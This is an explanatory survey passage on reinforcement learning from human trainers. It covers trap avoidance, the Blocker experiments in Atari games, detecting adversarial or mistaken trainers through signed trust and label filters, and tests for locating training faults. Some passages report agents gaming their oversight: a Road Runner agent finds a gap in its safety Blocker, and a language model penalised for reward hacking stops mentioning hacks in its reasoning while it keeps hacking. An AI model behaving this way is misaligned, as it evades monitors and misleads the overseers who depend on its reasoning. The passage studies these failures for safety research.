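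One proof assumes that the agent can reach every state from the starting state. In one of two objections he raised in the comments, Michael Cohen thought this limited the result to environments where every state can be reached from every other, which have no traps. This objection seems mistaken, because the assumption removes only states that the agent could never enter, and an agent can reach a trap from the start without being able to get back.

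Cohen also questioned a remark that standard regret bounds apply only when the agent starts afresh after each attempt. The objection seems fair, and in the formal paper, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Kosoy says more carefully that most known bounds either need such restarts or assume an environment without traps. The paper also lists as limits that the designer has to set the algorithm's parameters for a particular planning horizon and that the analysis covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions.

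The same approach can keep the agent out of states where the reward or the trainer's advice is unreliable, for instance because someone has tampered with them. Again, the trainer must never enter such a state from a reliable one. According to *New paper* (2019), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Kosoy was a research associate, the protection from traps also covers harmful changes the agent might make to itself. The summary also mentions a later variant with looser conditions, in which the agent can deal with catastrophes that the trainer couldn't prevent alone.

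The more recent *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proposes an agent that hands control to a trusted trainer when its own plans look risky. The agent's average regret relative to the best of its trainers approaches zero. If an event has a simple enough description, the agent's own planning won't cause it until a trainer has. Protection against a particular disaster therefore lasts only until a trainer causes it by mistake. The paper doesn't provide a version that a computer could run, and leaves that to future work.

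### When the human stops watching

A trainer who prevents disasters can also leave too soon. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested human intervention in three Atari games. They chose one outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe:

- In Pong, the agent moves its paddle too close to the bottom of the screen.
- In Space Invaders, it shoots its own defensive barriers.
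- In Road Runner, it loses a life on the first level.

For the first four and a half hours, Saunders or Sastry watched a slowed-down game and blocked every catastrophic action. Each time, the human substituted a safe move and the agent received a penalty. They then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions and take over for the rest of the agent's training.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When a human and then the Blocker oversaw the agents, there were no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, and the death rate in Road Runner fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

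Another group of agents began with a human who blocked every catastrophe. After that, nothing blocked their actions, but they still received penalties for catastrophes. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agents could earn in a game, so they could never gain by causing a catastrophe. These agents had far fewer catastrophes than the ones nobody had watched, but they never stopped having them.

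To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often trained Pong agents attempted a catastrophe while the Blocker was still there to stop them. These are the average numbers of attempts per game:

| How the agent chose its moves | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| With some randomness | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always its top choice | 0.079 | 0 |

The agents attempted catastrophes mostly because they were still learning and had partly forgotten the danger. Random moves explain only a small part of the problem. An agent that avoids the bottom of the screen rarely sees what happens there. Even after one agent had mastered Pong, its probability of making a catastrophic move swung between one in a billion and three in ten.

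The damage came from removing the human's protection, not from the help itself, since agents without any human did much worse. Removing it later might not have been any safer, because the agent kept forgetting for as long as it was learning. In a game, the agent takes the penalty and relearns the lesson. But if the first catastrophe were irreversible, an unprotected agent that attempted one at a rate of 0.012 per game would have about a 30% chance of lasting 100 games.

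Keeping a Blocker in place doesn't remove the effects of the trainer's mistakes. In Road Runner, an agent can score more by deliberately dying and repeating the first level than by going on to the second. An early Blocker prevented this for about 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it, a danger the Blocker didn't detect. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight.

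Saunders and colleagues then checked the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker and found labelling mistakes. After they spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the Blocker, the average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. The mistakes were honest, but the agent was in effect searching for any gap in the Blocker that would let it score more. Worst-case guarantees are therefore useful in practice even when every trainer is sincere, because the agent itself can seek out the errors that do the most damage.

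Having a person watch indefinitely isn't practical. In Pong, the human took about 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed about 120 examples of catastrophes, so the human had to watch for roughly four and a half hours. Once an agent has learned to avoid the danger, about one observation in 100,000 is a catastrophe, and collecting the same number of examples would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, Saunders and colleagues estimate that a human would have to watch for at least a year before the agent had seen every room with a ledge it could fall from. They suggest letting the human leave while the agent is in familiar territory and return when it approaches somewhere new, but the program that calls the human back must not miss any new danger.

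## Whether feedback alone can reveal an adversarial trainer

The guarantees against wrong answers hold whatever the trainer's motive. Designers would still like to know the motive, because they would give a confused trainer better instructions but remove a hostile one. The obvious place to look for evidence of it is the feedback.

Suppose a single trainer compares a robot's attempts at sorting objects and always prefers the attempt that puts more of them in the red bin. An honest trainer would do this if the objects belong in the red bin. So would an adversarial trainer who knows they belong in the blue bin and reverses every answer. Because the answers are the same, a robot with no other information about the task can't tell which trainer it has, however many comparisons it gets.

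Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. For a trainer, R is the goal of the task and the behaviour is the feedback, so an honest trainer's feedback is p(R). Now define a contrary planner, −p, which treats every reward as a penalty and every penalty as a reward. Applied to the opposite goal, it gives

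(−p)(−R) = p(R)

because the two minus signs cancel. This is the trainer who knows that the blue bin is right and reverses every answer.

If the planner can be anything, any goal fits the feedback. The trainer might prefer the red bin whatever the task is, perhaps because red is a favourite colour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the agent already knows how the person would behave in every situation, so more data wouldn't help. They also show that, whatever the agent does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some goal it can't rule out.

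### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Preferring the simplest explanation of the data, as scientists often do, doesn't reveal whether a trainer is reporting honestly or systematically lying. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and by that measure the two explanations are about equally simple. A program that picks the smallest number is as short as one that picks the largest, and reversing the signs in a list of rewards doesn't lengthen it. A programming language could give the right explanation a very short name, but its designer would have to know which explanation was right.

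Some useless explanations are also very short, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, or that their only goal is to do exactly what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that these are simpler than the true explanation, which has to include the details of human biases. For example, people offer different prices for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

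One objection to this conjecture is that human behaviour is complicated, so a complicated explanation could still be the shortest one that produces it. The argument may also prove too much. Someone could "explain" every event in the universe with a law that lists them all, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. One answer is that physicists mostly want predictions, and two explanations that predict the same behaviour are equally good for that, but an agent that will act on the inferred goal needs the right explanation. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* similarly distinguishes modelling people to predict them from modelling them to find out what they want.

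Even if the objection succeeds, it rules out only the useless explanations. The reversed pair, −p and −R, is still as simple as the true pair, and it is the one that matters for detecting an adversarial trainer.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the agent needs what they call normative assumptions, which it can't get from observation. They point out that people often agree when they judge each other's motives, so they must share such assumptions. The agent might only need to assume that its trainer is right more often than wrong. The policy-shaping formula for right and wrong labels also needs such an assumption, an estimate of the trainer's accuracy.

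### Trust that can be negative

With several trainers, the agent can compare them with one another. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each trainer a trust value α, which can be negative. It multiplies the reward difference in the usual formula for preference comparisons, so the chance that the trainer prefers attempt i to attempt j is

σ(α(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

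and Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the total rewards of the two attempts. If attempt i is worth 2 more than attempt j, the formula gives:

| Trust (α) | Chance of preferring the better attempt | Kind of trainer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | Reliable |
| 0.25 | 62% | Often wrong, but informative |
| 0 | 50% | Guessing |
| −1 | 12% | Reversing the answers |

A trainer with a trust of −1 is as useful as one with a trust of 1 if the agent flips the first trainer's answers. Earlier work on ranking fixed lists of items also used signed reliability. Hosseini and colleagues use it to learn a reward function while an agent is training on that function.

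The sign problem remains, because reversing the sign of every trust value and every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged. For example, a trust of 1 with a reward difference of 2 gives σ(2) = 0.88, and so does a trust of −1 with a reward difference of −2.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, this is the only serious ambiguity left. To see why, suppose the agent has so many answers that it knows each probability exactly. The log-odds of a trainer's answer then equal α(Rᵢ − Rⱼ). If two trainers compare the same two attempts and their log-odds are 2 and −1, the second trainer's trust must be −0.5 times the first's, whatever the attempts are worth. The agent can now put both trainers' other answers on one scale, and it can extend that scale to everyone else through further overlaps. The conditions ensure that the scale reaches everything:

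- A chain of comparisons must link all the attempts. Comparisons by trainers with zero trust don't count.
- Shared comparisons must link all the trainers with nonzero trust, either directly or through other trainers. The two attempts in each shared comparison must differ in reward.

Any two explanations that fit the answers equally well are then related by

R′ = aR + b and α′ = α/a

where a is any number except zero. Adding b to every reward changes no comparison. A positive a changes only the units, and the agent can fix those by setting the largest trust value to 1 or −1. A negative a turns the whole task upside down, so that the agent looks for the worst attempts.

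So comparing trainers shows which of them agree, but not which are right. If three trainers agree and a fourth always contradicts them, either the fourth or the other three may be adversaries.

### Letting the majority decide

Hosseini and colleagues choose between the two explanations by assuming that reliable trainers outnumber adversarial ones. Their method starts with a reward function that rates every attempt at zero and gives every trainer the same small positive trust value, so the first update is roughly a vote. Once the learned rewards favor some attempts over others, trainers who agree with them keep a positive trust value, while the value for trainers who consistently disagree falls below zero.

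They tested this on 500 made-up attempts with known rewards. Each simulated trainer compared 256 pairs that no other trainer saw. They ran each mixture of trainers 200 times and counted a run as correct if the learned rewards had a correlation above 0.5 with the true ones:

| Trainers | Starting from zero | Starting from large random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 100% | 18% |
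| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

With three reliable trainers and one adversary, the average trust was about 0.84 for the reliable trainers and −0.84 for the adversary. With one reliable trainer and three adversaries, the method confidently learned the wrong task.

With large random starting rewards, the same honest answers usually produced the wrong result, so a designer who saw only the finished agent might wrongly blame the trainers. Hosseini and colleagues explain that the random rewards point in an arbitrary direction before anyone has voted. That would explain a success rate of about half, but not one of 18%. Perhaps the random rewards make confident predictions that turn out wrong, which lowers the method's trust in every trainer. Trust starts at 0.01, so it could easily drop below zero even for reliable trainers, and the method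 would then learn the opposite of what most trainers said. That would also explain why a large random start helped when most trainers were adversarial. Smaller random starts did little damage. With typical starting differences of up to 0.5, about what an ordinary neural network would produce, at least 92% of runs were correct in every mixture where reliable trainers outnumbered adversaries.

The experiments with ten trainers covered all 66 mixtures of reliable, guessing and adversarial trainers. When reliable trainers outnumbered adversaries, about 99% of runs were correct on average. When there were equal numbers of each, the result was close to chance, and when adversaries outnumbered reliable trainers, the method learned the reversed task. Guessing trainers made little difference except near a tie, so reliable trainers only have to outnumber the adversaries, even if they aren't a majority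 of the whole group.

Signed trust also worked when an agent learned from the rewards as it went. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to sweep an object into a target, and one of the four trainers reversed every preference. The agent using signed trust succeeded in about 85% of attempts, compared with 100% for an agent that received the true reward. The success rate with PEBBLE, a standard method that treats all trainers alike, stayed near zero. A simulated cheetah scored about 800 with signed trust and at most 570 with any of the other methods tested.

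In a walking task, an agent learned from five trainers, of whom two were reliable and two were guessing. After 500 comparisons, the agent scored 533 when the fifth trainer was an adversary, whose answers it could flip, and 263 when the fifth was also guessing. The researchers could compare four such pairs of trainer groups, and the agent did better with the adversary in three of them.

The theorem doesn't cover these robot tests, because the trainers had no comparisons in common. Only the shared reward function connected their answers. The adversaries were also the easiest kind to detect, since they always reversed their preferences.

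### Adversaries who pass for sincere trainers

An adversary who lies only some of the time is much harder to recognise. Suppose a trainer's answers follow the formula with a trust of 1, except that the trainer reverses a quarter of them at random. If one attempt is worth 2 more than the other, the chance of preferring it is

0.75 × 0.88 + 0.25 × 0.12 ≈ 0.69

A sincere but unreliable trainer with a trust of 0.4 would give the same figure. An adversary who reverses half the answers is right 50% of the time, the same as someone who guesses. Hosseini and colleagues tested adversaries who lied half the time and a quarter of the time, each alongside three reliable trainers. The first got a trust value near zero, and the second got a slightly positive one. The method still learned the right task in every run, so it limited the damage, but it didn't identify the adversary.

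Those lies were random. A cleverer adversary could build trust by answering honestly when little was at stake, then lie about the comparisons that mattered most. A single trust value would average the honest answers and the lies together. Hosseini and colleagues didn't test such an adversary.

An adversarial trainer may not need to lie to hinder a learner. In *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021) simulated a trainer who picked one correct example at a time from a batch of 20. A helpful trainer picked the example that would teach the learner most, and an adversarial one picked the example that would teach it least. An ordinary learner barely improved with the adversarial trainer. A learner that knew the trainer was choosing unhelpfully still learned well, because each choice gave it information about the examples the trainer had passed over.

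Checking the labels for errors would never expose this trainer, because the labels are all correct. Someone who could see the whole batch might notice that the examples were poorly chosen, but a sincere trainer who was bad at teaching might choose poorly too. The researchers told the learner which kind of trainer it had. When the examples were random, a learner that assumed its trainer was helpful gained nothing from the assumption. Yuan and colleagues suspect that it inferred too much from the examples.

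Negative trust doesn't prove bad intent either. A sincere trainer who has misread the instructions and presses the left key to mean "worse" will reverse every answer. The method will give that trainer the same trust value as a saboteur and correct both trainers' feedback in the same way. This helps in training the agent, but the designer can't tell from the trust value whether to explain the keys again or dismiss the trainer.

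### When the majority is sincerely wrong

The method judges each trainer by agreement with the others, so it will treat a mistake that most of them share as correct. Suppose three trainers prefer polished answers that contain errors, and a fourth notices the errors. If this happens in a fifth of the comparisons, the careful trainer will look much like an adversary who lies a fifth of the time, and the method will reduce that trainer's influence. If it happens in nearly all of them, the method's trust in the careful trainer will turn negative, and it will count each of that trainer's correct choices as evidence for the wrong answer.

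Trainers can also disagree because they want different things. Suppose three members of a household want a cleaning robot to be fast and the fourth wants it to be quiet. If faster cleaning is always louder, the fourth person's answers will be the reverse of the others', and a robot that flips a dissenter's answers will treat the preference for quiet as a further reason to be loud. Hosseini and colleagues warn that flipping answers makes sense only when everyone shares a goal.

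Disagreement is common in practice. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) note in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* that data labellers and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time in three large language-model projects. Freedman and colleagues study how an agent should choose which trainer to ask when trainers differ in cost and reliability. They too assume that all trainers want the same thing, and leave conflicts between values to social choice theory, which studies how to combine people's preferences. The worst trainer in their model guesses at random, so the model cannot represent an adversary.

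A trainer's reliability can also depend on the subject. A nurse may be an excellent judge of medical answers and a poor judge of computer code. With a single trust value, the program will rely too little on the nurse for medicine and too much for code. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, simulated four trainers who each specialised in a different part of a task. They compared asking a random trainer with asking the best one for each comparison, and measured the average final score over five runs:

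| Task | Random trainer | Best trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 259 | 890 |
| Balancing a pole | 396 | 756 |

In the pole task, the scores varied so much between runs that the size of the gain is uncertain. The researchers also gave the program each trainer's area of expertise, which it would normally have to work out. Some comparisons fell outside everyone's expertise because the two attempts came from different areas. The best results in each task came from methods that favoured comparisons between similar attempts. But in the pole task, selecting for similarity alone lowered the score to 580, possibly because the agent learned little from such comparisons.

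A mistaken specialist could look like a part-time adversary, since both are right in some places and wrong in others. Letting trust vary with the situation could help the agent use a specialist's knowledge, but Hosseini and colleagues leave this to future work. With a separate trust value for each subject, the agent would have more signs to determine. Each subject would need either its own reliable majority or enough links to the other subjects.

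### Close calls and obvious mistakes

The pattern of a trainer's errors might give something away. The formula σ(α(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)) describes someone who mostly goes wrong on close calls, which is a common assumption about sincere people. Other simulated trainers make mistakes everywhere at the same rate. These are the chances of a wrong answer for a trainer with a trust of 1 and for one who reverses 10% of all correct answers:

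| True difference in reward | Errs on close calls | Errs everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 10% |
| 1 | 27% | 10% |
| 4 | 2% | 10% |

The trainer who errs on all kinds of comparisons can do more damage than one who errs only on close calls, even with fewer mistakes overall. The learning method usually assumes that errors happen on close calls, so when the trainer prefers a much worse attempt, the method treats this as strong evidence that the attempt was good. A mistake on a close call changes the method's estimates much less.

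Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, simulated both kinds of trainer for a robot arm that had to press a button. With a trainer who erred mainly on close calls, a standard method succeeded 71.8% of the time. A different standard method, trained for longer, succeeded 16.0% of the time when the trainer reversed 10% of answers at random, and 2.3% of the time when the trainer reversed 15%. Only the last two figures are directly comparable, and they show how much harm a few extra random reversals can do.

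Cao and colleagues then gave the agent a rough hand-written reward and had it learn corrections to that reward from the comparisons. Success rose to 98.8% when 10% of answers were reversed and to 46.0% when 15% were reversed. Another source of information about the task therefore made the agent much less vulnerable to the trainer's mistakes.

Researchers also simulate trainers who call similar attempts a tie, refuse to choose between two poor attempts, or give too much weight to the end of a clip. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) focuses on random reversals because earlier tests found them especially harmful.

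A trainer who often gets obvious comparisons wrong may be hostile, but could also be tired, distracted or confused about the keys. A careful adversary would avoid obvious lies and instead favour the same side in every close call. These choices would all push the agent the same way, whereas an honest trainer's errors on close calls tend to cancel out. To the agent, the adversary's choices could look like a slight difference in taste.

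### Filtering answers or rating trainers

Some methods look for individual wrong labels without considering who gave them. *CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) adds a filter to a neural-network version of COACH, the method that uses a trainer's feedback as an estimate of the advantage. The filter is a classifier that predicts whether the trainer should call an action good or bad. It is first trained on a small set of labels known to be correct. The program then ranks each new batch of labels by how badly they fit the classifier's predictions. If the expected error rate is 30%, the program keeps the best-fitting 70% of labels, flips some of the worst-fitting ones and drops the rest. The agent and the classifier both learn from the kept and flipped labels.

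With a scripted trainer whose labels were wrong 30% of the time, agents with the filter did well in three simple tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft, and finding a key to open a door. At 40%, they still did better than agents without it, but learning was less stable, and the spacecraft's average score fell short of a successful landing. The filter mattered most when labels were limited. With unlimited labels, the unfiltered method eventually learned the pole task even when 40% were wrong, because correct labels still outnumbered wrong ones.

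Cheng and colleagues built a similar filter for preference comparisons. It uses the current reward model to calculate the probability of each answer the trainer gives. For example, it might keep any answer with a probability above 14%, flip any answer below 2% and ignore those in between. The filter relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, which makes wrong answers look improbable to the reward model early in training.

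The filter judges answers by a model that may itself be wrong. If it is, the filter rejects correct answers that contradict the model, and the model learns from answers that agree with it and becomes more confident. Cheng and colleagues reduce this risk by making the filter more tolerant early in training and by giving the reward model some training before the first comparison. That initial training rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, so it gives the model a more stable start but no information about what the trainer wants.

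Rating trainers has an advantage when one person is consistently wrong, because evidence about that person adds up. Suppose the reward model gives the better attempt in each pair a 70% chance of being preferred, and a trainer chooses the worse one. The odds favour the trainer reversing answers by only 7 to 3, which isn't much reason to flip that answer. But if the trainer chooses the worse attempt in 14 pairs out of 20, the combined odds are (7/3)⁸, or about 880 to 1. The program can then flip all of that trainer's answers, including those that would not have looked suspicious individually.

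In the sweeping task with one adversary among four trainers, RIME's success rate levelled off at about half that of signed trust. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that RIME wasn't designed for trainers who reverse every answer. When they replaced the adversary with a trainer who guessed, the gap narrowed. They didn't test a group in which every trainer makes occasional mistakes, which should suit a filter like RIME best. From a trust value, the agent can learn that a trainer is wrong 10% of the time, but not which answers to discard. A filter also works with a single trainer, or when nobody has recorded who gave which answer.

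Both approaches still have the sign problem. If most labels were wrong, a filter without correct examples to start from would tend to keep the wrong labels and flip the right ones. Li and colleagues assume an error rate below 50% and tell the program what the rate is. They also give it the small set of correct labels, as few as 25 in one test at 30% error. When 30% of that starting set was wrong too, performance began to decline.

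Checking a trainer's feedback against a few answers known to be correct can help show whether the trainer is adversarial, which no amount of ordinary feedback can do. Suppose a trainer has a trust of either 1 or −1, and the agent already knows which attempt is better in three pairs, where the attempts in each pair differ by 2. If the trainer gets all three right, the odds are about 400 to 1 that the trust is positive. An adversary could still defeat this check by recognising those three pairs and answering them honestly.

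## Tests that separate a fault in the trainer, the method or the environment

A designer who suspects a trainer should first find out whether the trainer's feedback caused the damage. The learning method may have misused good feedback, or the agent may have been unable to learn the task from any trainer. The designer can test these possibilities by replacing one part of the setup at a time and checking whether the failure goes away.

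The framework of Abel and colleagues makes these tests fairly easy. A program passes messages between the person, the agent and the environment, and treats each as a box with inputs and outputs. A script can therefore replace the person, or one agent can replace another, as long as the messages keep the same form. But the person can't tailor advice to how the agent learns, and the agent can't ask for advice where it is most uncertain.

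### Five versions of the same training

Five versions cover most of the possibilities:

- The agent learns alone from the environment reward. This is the baseline for measuring harm.
- The agent learns with a scripted trainer that gives correct feedback, using the same buttons as the person and pressing them about as often.
- The agent learns with the person.
- The agent learns with the person again, but the program interprets the feedback by a different rule, for example as a judgment of one action instead of a reward to add up.
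- A different learner attempts the task, or a planner that already knows how the environment works.

An agent that learns only from people needs a baseline from another source. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of standard tests for learning from preference comparisons, trains a second agent directly on the true reward and divides the first agent's score by the second's. A result of 0.5 means that the agent trained on comparisons scored half as much. The raw scores matter too, because 5 against 10 and 50 against 100 both give 0.5, so the ratio doesn't show whether the task was too hard for the learner.

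In this table, "good" means good enough for the task:

| Agent alone | Correct script | Person | Person, other rule | Other learner or planner | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Poor | Good | Good | The rule for interpreting this person's feedback |
| Good | Good | Poor | Poor | Good | The feedback itself |
| Good | Poor | Poor | Good | Good | A method that fails even with correct feedback |
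| Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good | The base learner |
| Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | The environment, or the way of scoring |

If the agent does poorly alone, no worse with the person, and well with the script, the person has failed to help but has done no harm. A fault in "the feedback itself" could mean that the trainer was ignorant, distracted or hostile, that the trainer couldn't see what happened, or that the designer hasn't yet tried the right rule.

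### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a simulated robot has to carry cups to a sink. A person trains it with a "good" button and a "bad" button, and the program adds the presses to the environment reward. After 63 runs of each version, the robot delivers this share of the cups on average:

| Version | Cups delivered |
|---|---|
| Robot alone | 62% |
| Correct scripted trainer | 81% |
| Person | 35% |
| Person, with presses used only to choose the next action | 76% |
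| Planner that knows the layout | 97% |

The person's feedback has lowered the robot's score by 27 percentage points. The planner's score shows that the task is possible, and the script's score shows that the robot can benefit from the buttons even when the program adds up the presses. The person's presses must also contain useful information, because the robot beats its unaided score when the program uses them differently. The most likely fault is therefore the combination of this person's habits and a program that adds up the presses.

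If the results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between 81% and 76% is about −2 to 12 points. So there is no good evidence that the person's understanding of the task was worse than the one coded into the script.

If too much praise is the problem, the robot should be going round a loop where the recorded presses add up to more than zero, which the designer can check. The designer can also make the script copy the person's habit of leaving out four in five "bad" presses. If the script's score drops to about 35%, that habit is enough to explain the failure. If the score stays near 81%, the failure has another cause.

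### Scripts with one flaw at a time

Lee and colleagues use scripts in this way. Their perfect trainer always prefers the clip with the higher true reward, and each of the other versions changes one thing. One errs mostly on close calls, another reverses 10% of its answers, a third skips pairs of poor clips, a fourth calls ties, and a fifth favours the end of a clip. The fifth gives each step 10% less weight than the next, so the first step of a 50-step clip counts about 0.6% as much as the last.

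They tested two learning methods, PEBBLE and an older one, on two walking tasks and two robot arm tasks, running each combination ten times. Both methods did fairly well when all the answers were correct and often did poorly when some were wrong. Label smoothing, a standard remedy that makes the reward model treat every answer as slightly less certain, didn't help. Cheng and colleagues later tested their filter for wrong answers with the same set of trainers, which makes it easier to compare methods across papers.

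The perfect scripted trainer wasn't always the most useful one. In a four-legged walking task, agents did better with a trainer that called ties or skipped some pairs. Perhaps a trainer that must always pick a winner teaches the reward model distinctions that don't matter. A person may therefore do better than the perfect scripted trainer, so its score shouldn't be treated as an upper limit.

Taylor, Nissen and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance*, recommend using scripted trainers to get enough data, but say it isn't clear when the results apply to people. They cite earlier work in which people with no background in robotics taught robots differently from roboticists, and the difference affected how well some algorithms performed. A script written by a roboticist may also teach differently from people without that background.

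People also behave differently when the buttons change. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) had ten people rate an agent's actions and another ten recommend actions, none of whom knew anything about machine learning. The people who recommended actions were more accurate, gave more advice per attempt and were willing to help for longer. Recommendations can also carry more information, since naming one of eight actions gives up to three bits and a yes or no gives at most one. A designer testing a different rule for interpreting feedback should therefore keep the buttons and instructions the same, so that the trainer's behaviour doesn't change along with the rule.

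### Methods that fail with correct feedback

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) introduces a set of small tasks that work like unit tests in software. Each task checks one ability, so a failure points to one cause. In one pair of tasks, the agent can keep moving between two states until time runs out, or it can end the attempt early. Every step earns 1 point in the first task, so the agent should keep going, but loses 1 point in the second, so it should stop at once.

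In one test, three implementations of GAIL, a method for imitating demonstrations, learned from a perfect expert's demonstrations. Two matched the expert when the agent should keep going but did worse than random moves when it should stop. The third succeeded when the agent should stop and failed when it should keep going. A common programming mistake, counting the end of an attempt as worth zero, can cause this. The agent then tends to keep going if its learned rewards are all positive and to stop if they are all negative. A designer who had tried only one implementation might have blamed the demonstrations.

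Freire and colleagues also tested a method that learns from preference comparisons, and gave it only correct answers. It did worse than the methods that learned from demonstrations when the agent had to find one particular sequence of moves. They attribute this to the agent's control over what the trainer sees. If the agent reaches a very good state halfway through training, the reward model has not been trained on that state and may well give it a low value, so the agent learns to avoid it. The trainer then sees no more clips of that state and cannot correct the mistake.

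To check this explanation, they made 10% of the moves in the clips random, which improved performance on that task. A bonus for situations that rarely appeared in the comparisons also helped there but did badly in two other tasks, probably because the agent explored too much.

The fault can be in the theory, as it was with the mistaken proof behind dynamic potential-based advice, or in what a reward or penalty applies to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally affected a language model's written reasoning. Words related to hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

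Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) also reports that signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run. If the number of hacks rose by the same proportion, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

Google also had a substitution test, a comparable run in which the grader no longer had access to the model's reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacking less, although it comes from a single pair of runs. The comparison doesn't show whether the penalty also caused the rise in hacking. Nobody had given dishonest feedback, so a search for a bad trainer would have found nothing.

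### Environments that make a good trainer look bad

Suppose the robot with the cups comes to two junctions that look identical to it. The sink is to the left at one and to the right at the other. A person who can see the whole map recommends left at the first junction and right at the second, and is correct both times. To the robot, this is contradictory advice about the same junction, and a program that estimated the trainer's reliability from it would rate the advice as random. If the robot meets both junctions equally often and has no memory, it will take the wrong turn half the time whatever it learns.

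A new trainer wouldn't remove the contradictions. They would disappear if the robot could remember how it reached each junction, or if the designer added the missing information to the robot's observations.

Lee and colleagues avoided such problems by giving their agents precise information about the robot's body instead of camera images, and by using tasks with frequent rewards. Their tests are therefore good for isolating a trainer's mistakes, but they won't reveal a fault in the environment.

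Rare rewards can even make a correct script useless. One of Freire and colleagues' tasks requires ten choices between two moves and gives a reward only if all ten are right, which random moves achieve about once in 1,024 attempts. A script that compares attempts by their total reward will almost always be comparing zero with zero, and in a tie Lee and colleagues' perfect trainer selects the second clip. A person could see that one attempt got further than the other, so the script may fail where the person succeeds. For such a task, the designer should write a script that measures progress.

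Language models have the same problem with tasks they almost always fail. In a common training method, the model makes several attempts at the same question and learns from the differences between their scores. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and makes eight at a time, all eight will fail about 99.2% of the time, leaving no differences to learn from.

In *What Broke & Why*, a guide to failed training runs, Verma (2026) suggests checking the program that extracts the model's final answer if the reward stays at zero, since a fault there could make correct answers score nothing. If some rewards come in but the success rate stays flat, the task may be too hard for the model. In one of his or her own projects, Verma tried to train a 14-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in whole code repositories. The training eventually ran stably, but the model still wasn't learning.

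The designer can often tell whether the reward is rare or the task is too hard by starting the agent close to the goal. If the agent learns the last step, then the last two and so on, it probably just wasn't finding the reward from further away. If it can't learn even the last step, the more likely causes are missing information, a broken reward or a learner that isn't capable enough for the task.

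A misspecified reward, by contrast, produces good scores but bad behaviour. Replacing the learner with a better one may make the behaviour worse. A perfect planner given Randløv and Alstrøm's reward would also have ridden the bicycle in circles. The designer needs a second measure of success that the agent isn't trained on. In another of Verma's runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

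### Old recordings and combined faults

Recording a person's feedback once and using it to train every other agent can itself cause a failure. In one of Freire and colleagues' tasks, an expert starts at the root of a small branching tree and always goes to the best endpoint. The learner starts on the other branch and can't reach that endpoint. The demonstrations are perfect but contain nothing about the choice that the learner has to make. Live preference comparisons could provide that information.

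Recorded feedback may also suit only an agent of the same ability as the one it was recorded with, because people adjust their feedback as an agent improves. If an agent does poorly with recorded feedback, the designer should test it live with the same person before blaming the agent or the person.

Faults can also combine. Freire and colleagues include a task with a safe route to a goal worth 1 point and a shortcut that is equally likely to reach the goal or to lose 100 points. Some learning methods assume that a skilled person can reliably follow any high-reward route. These methods may rate the shortcut by its best outcome and so treat it as the route the reward favours. This error wouldn't occur if the shortcut always led to the same place, so it requires both a random environment and a method that wrongly assumes the outcome can be controlled.

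To find such combinations, the designer has to change two parts separately and then together. In the robot example, the correct script worked with the adding-up rule, and the person worked with the other rule. Only the person and the adding-up rule together caused harm. If the designer had replaced only one of them, they could have blamed that part for all the harm.

An improvement after a change doesn't prove that the changed part was at fault. Freire and colleagues added columns of random numbers to an agent's observations, which should only make learning harder, yet the preference method averaged a higher score with 50 of these columns than with 5. They suspect that the added randomness kept the agent exploring and made training more stable. The original fault was probably in how the method explored, and the noise made up for it.

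### How many runs it takes

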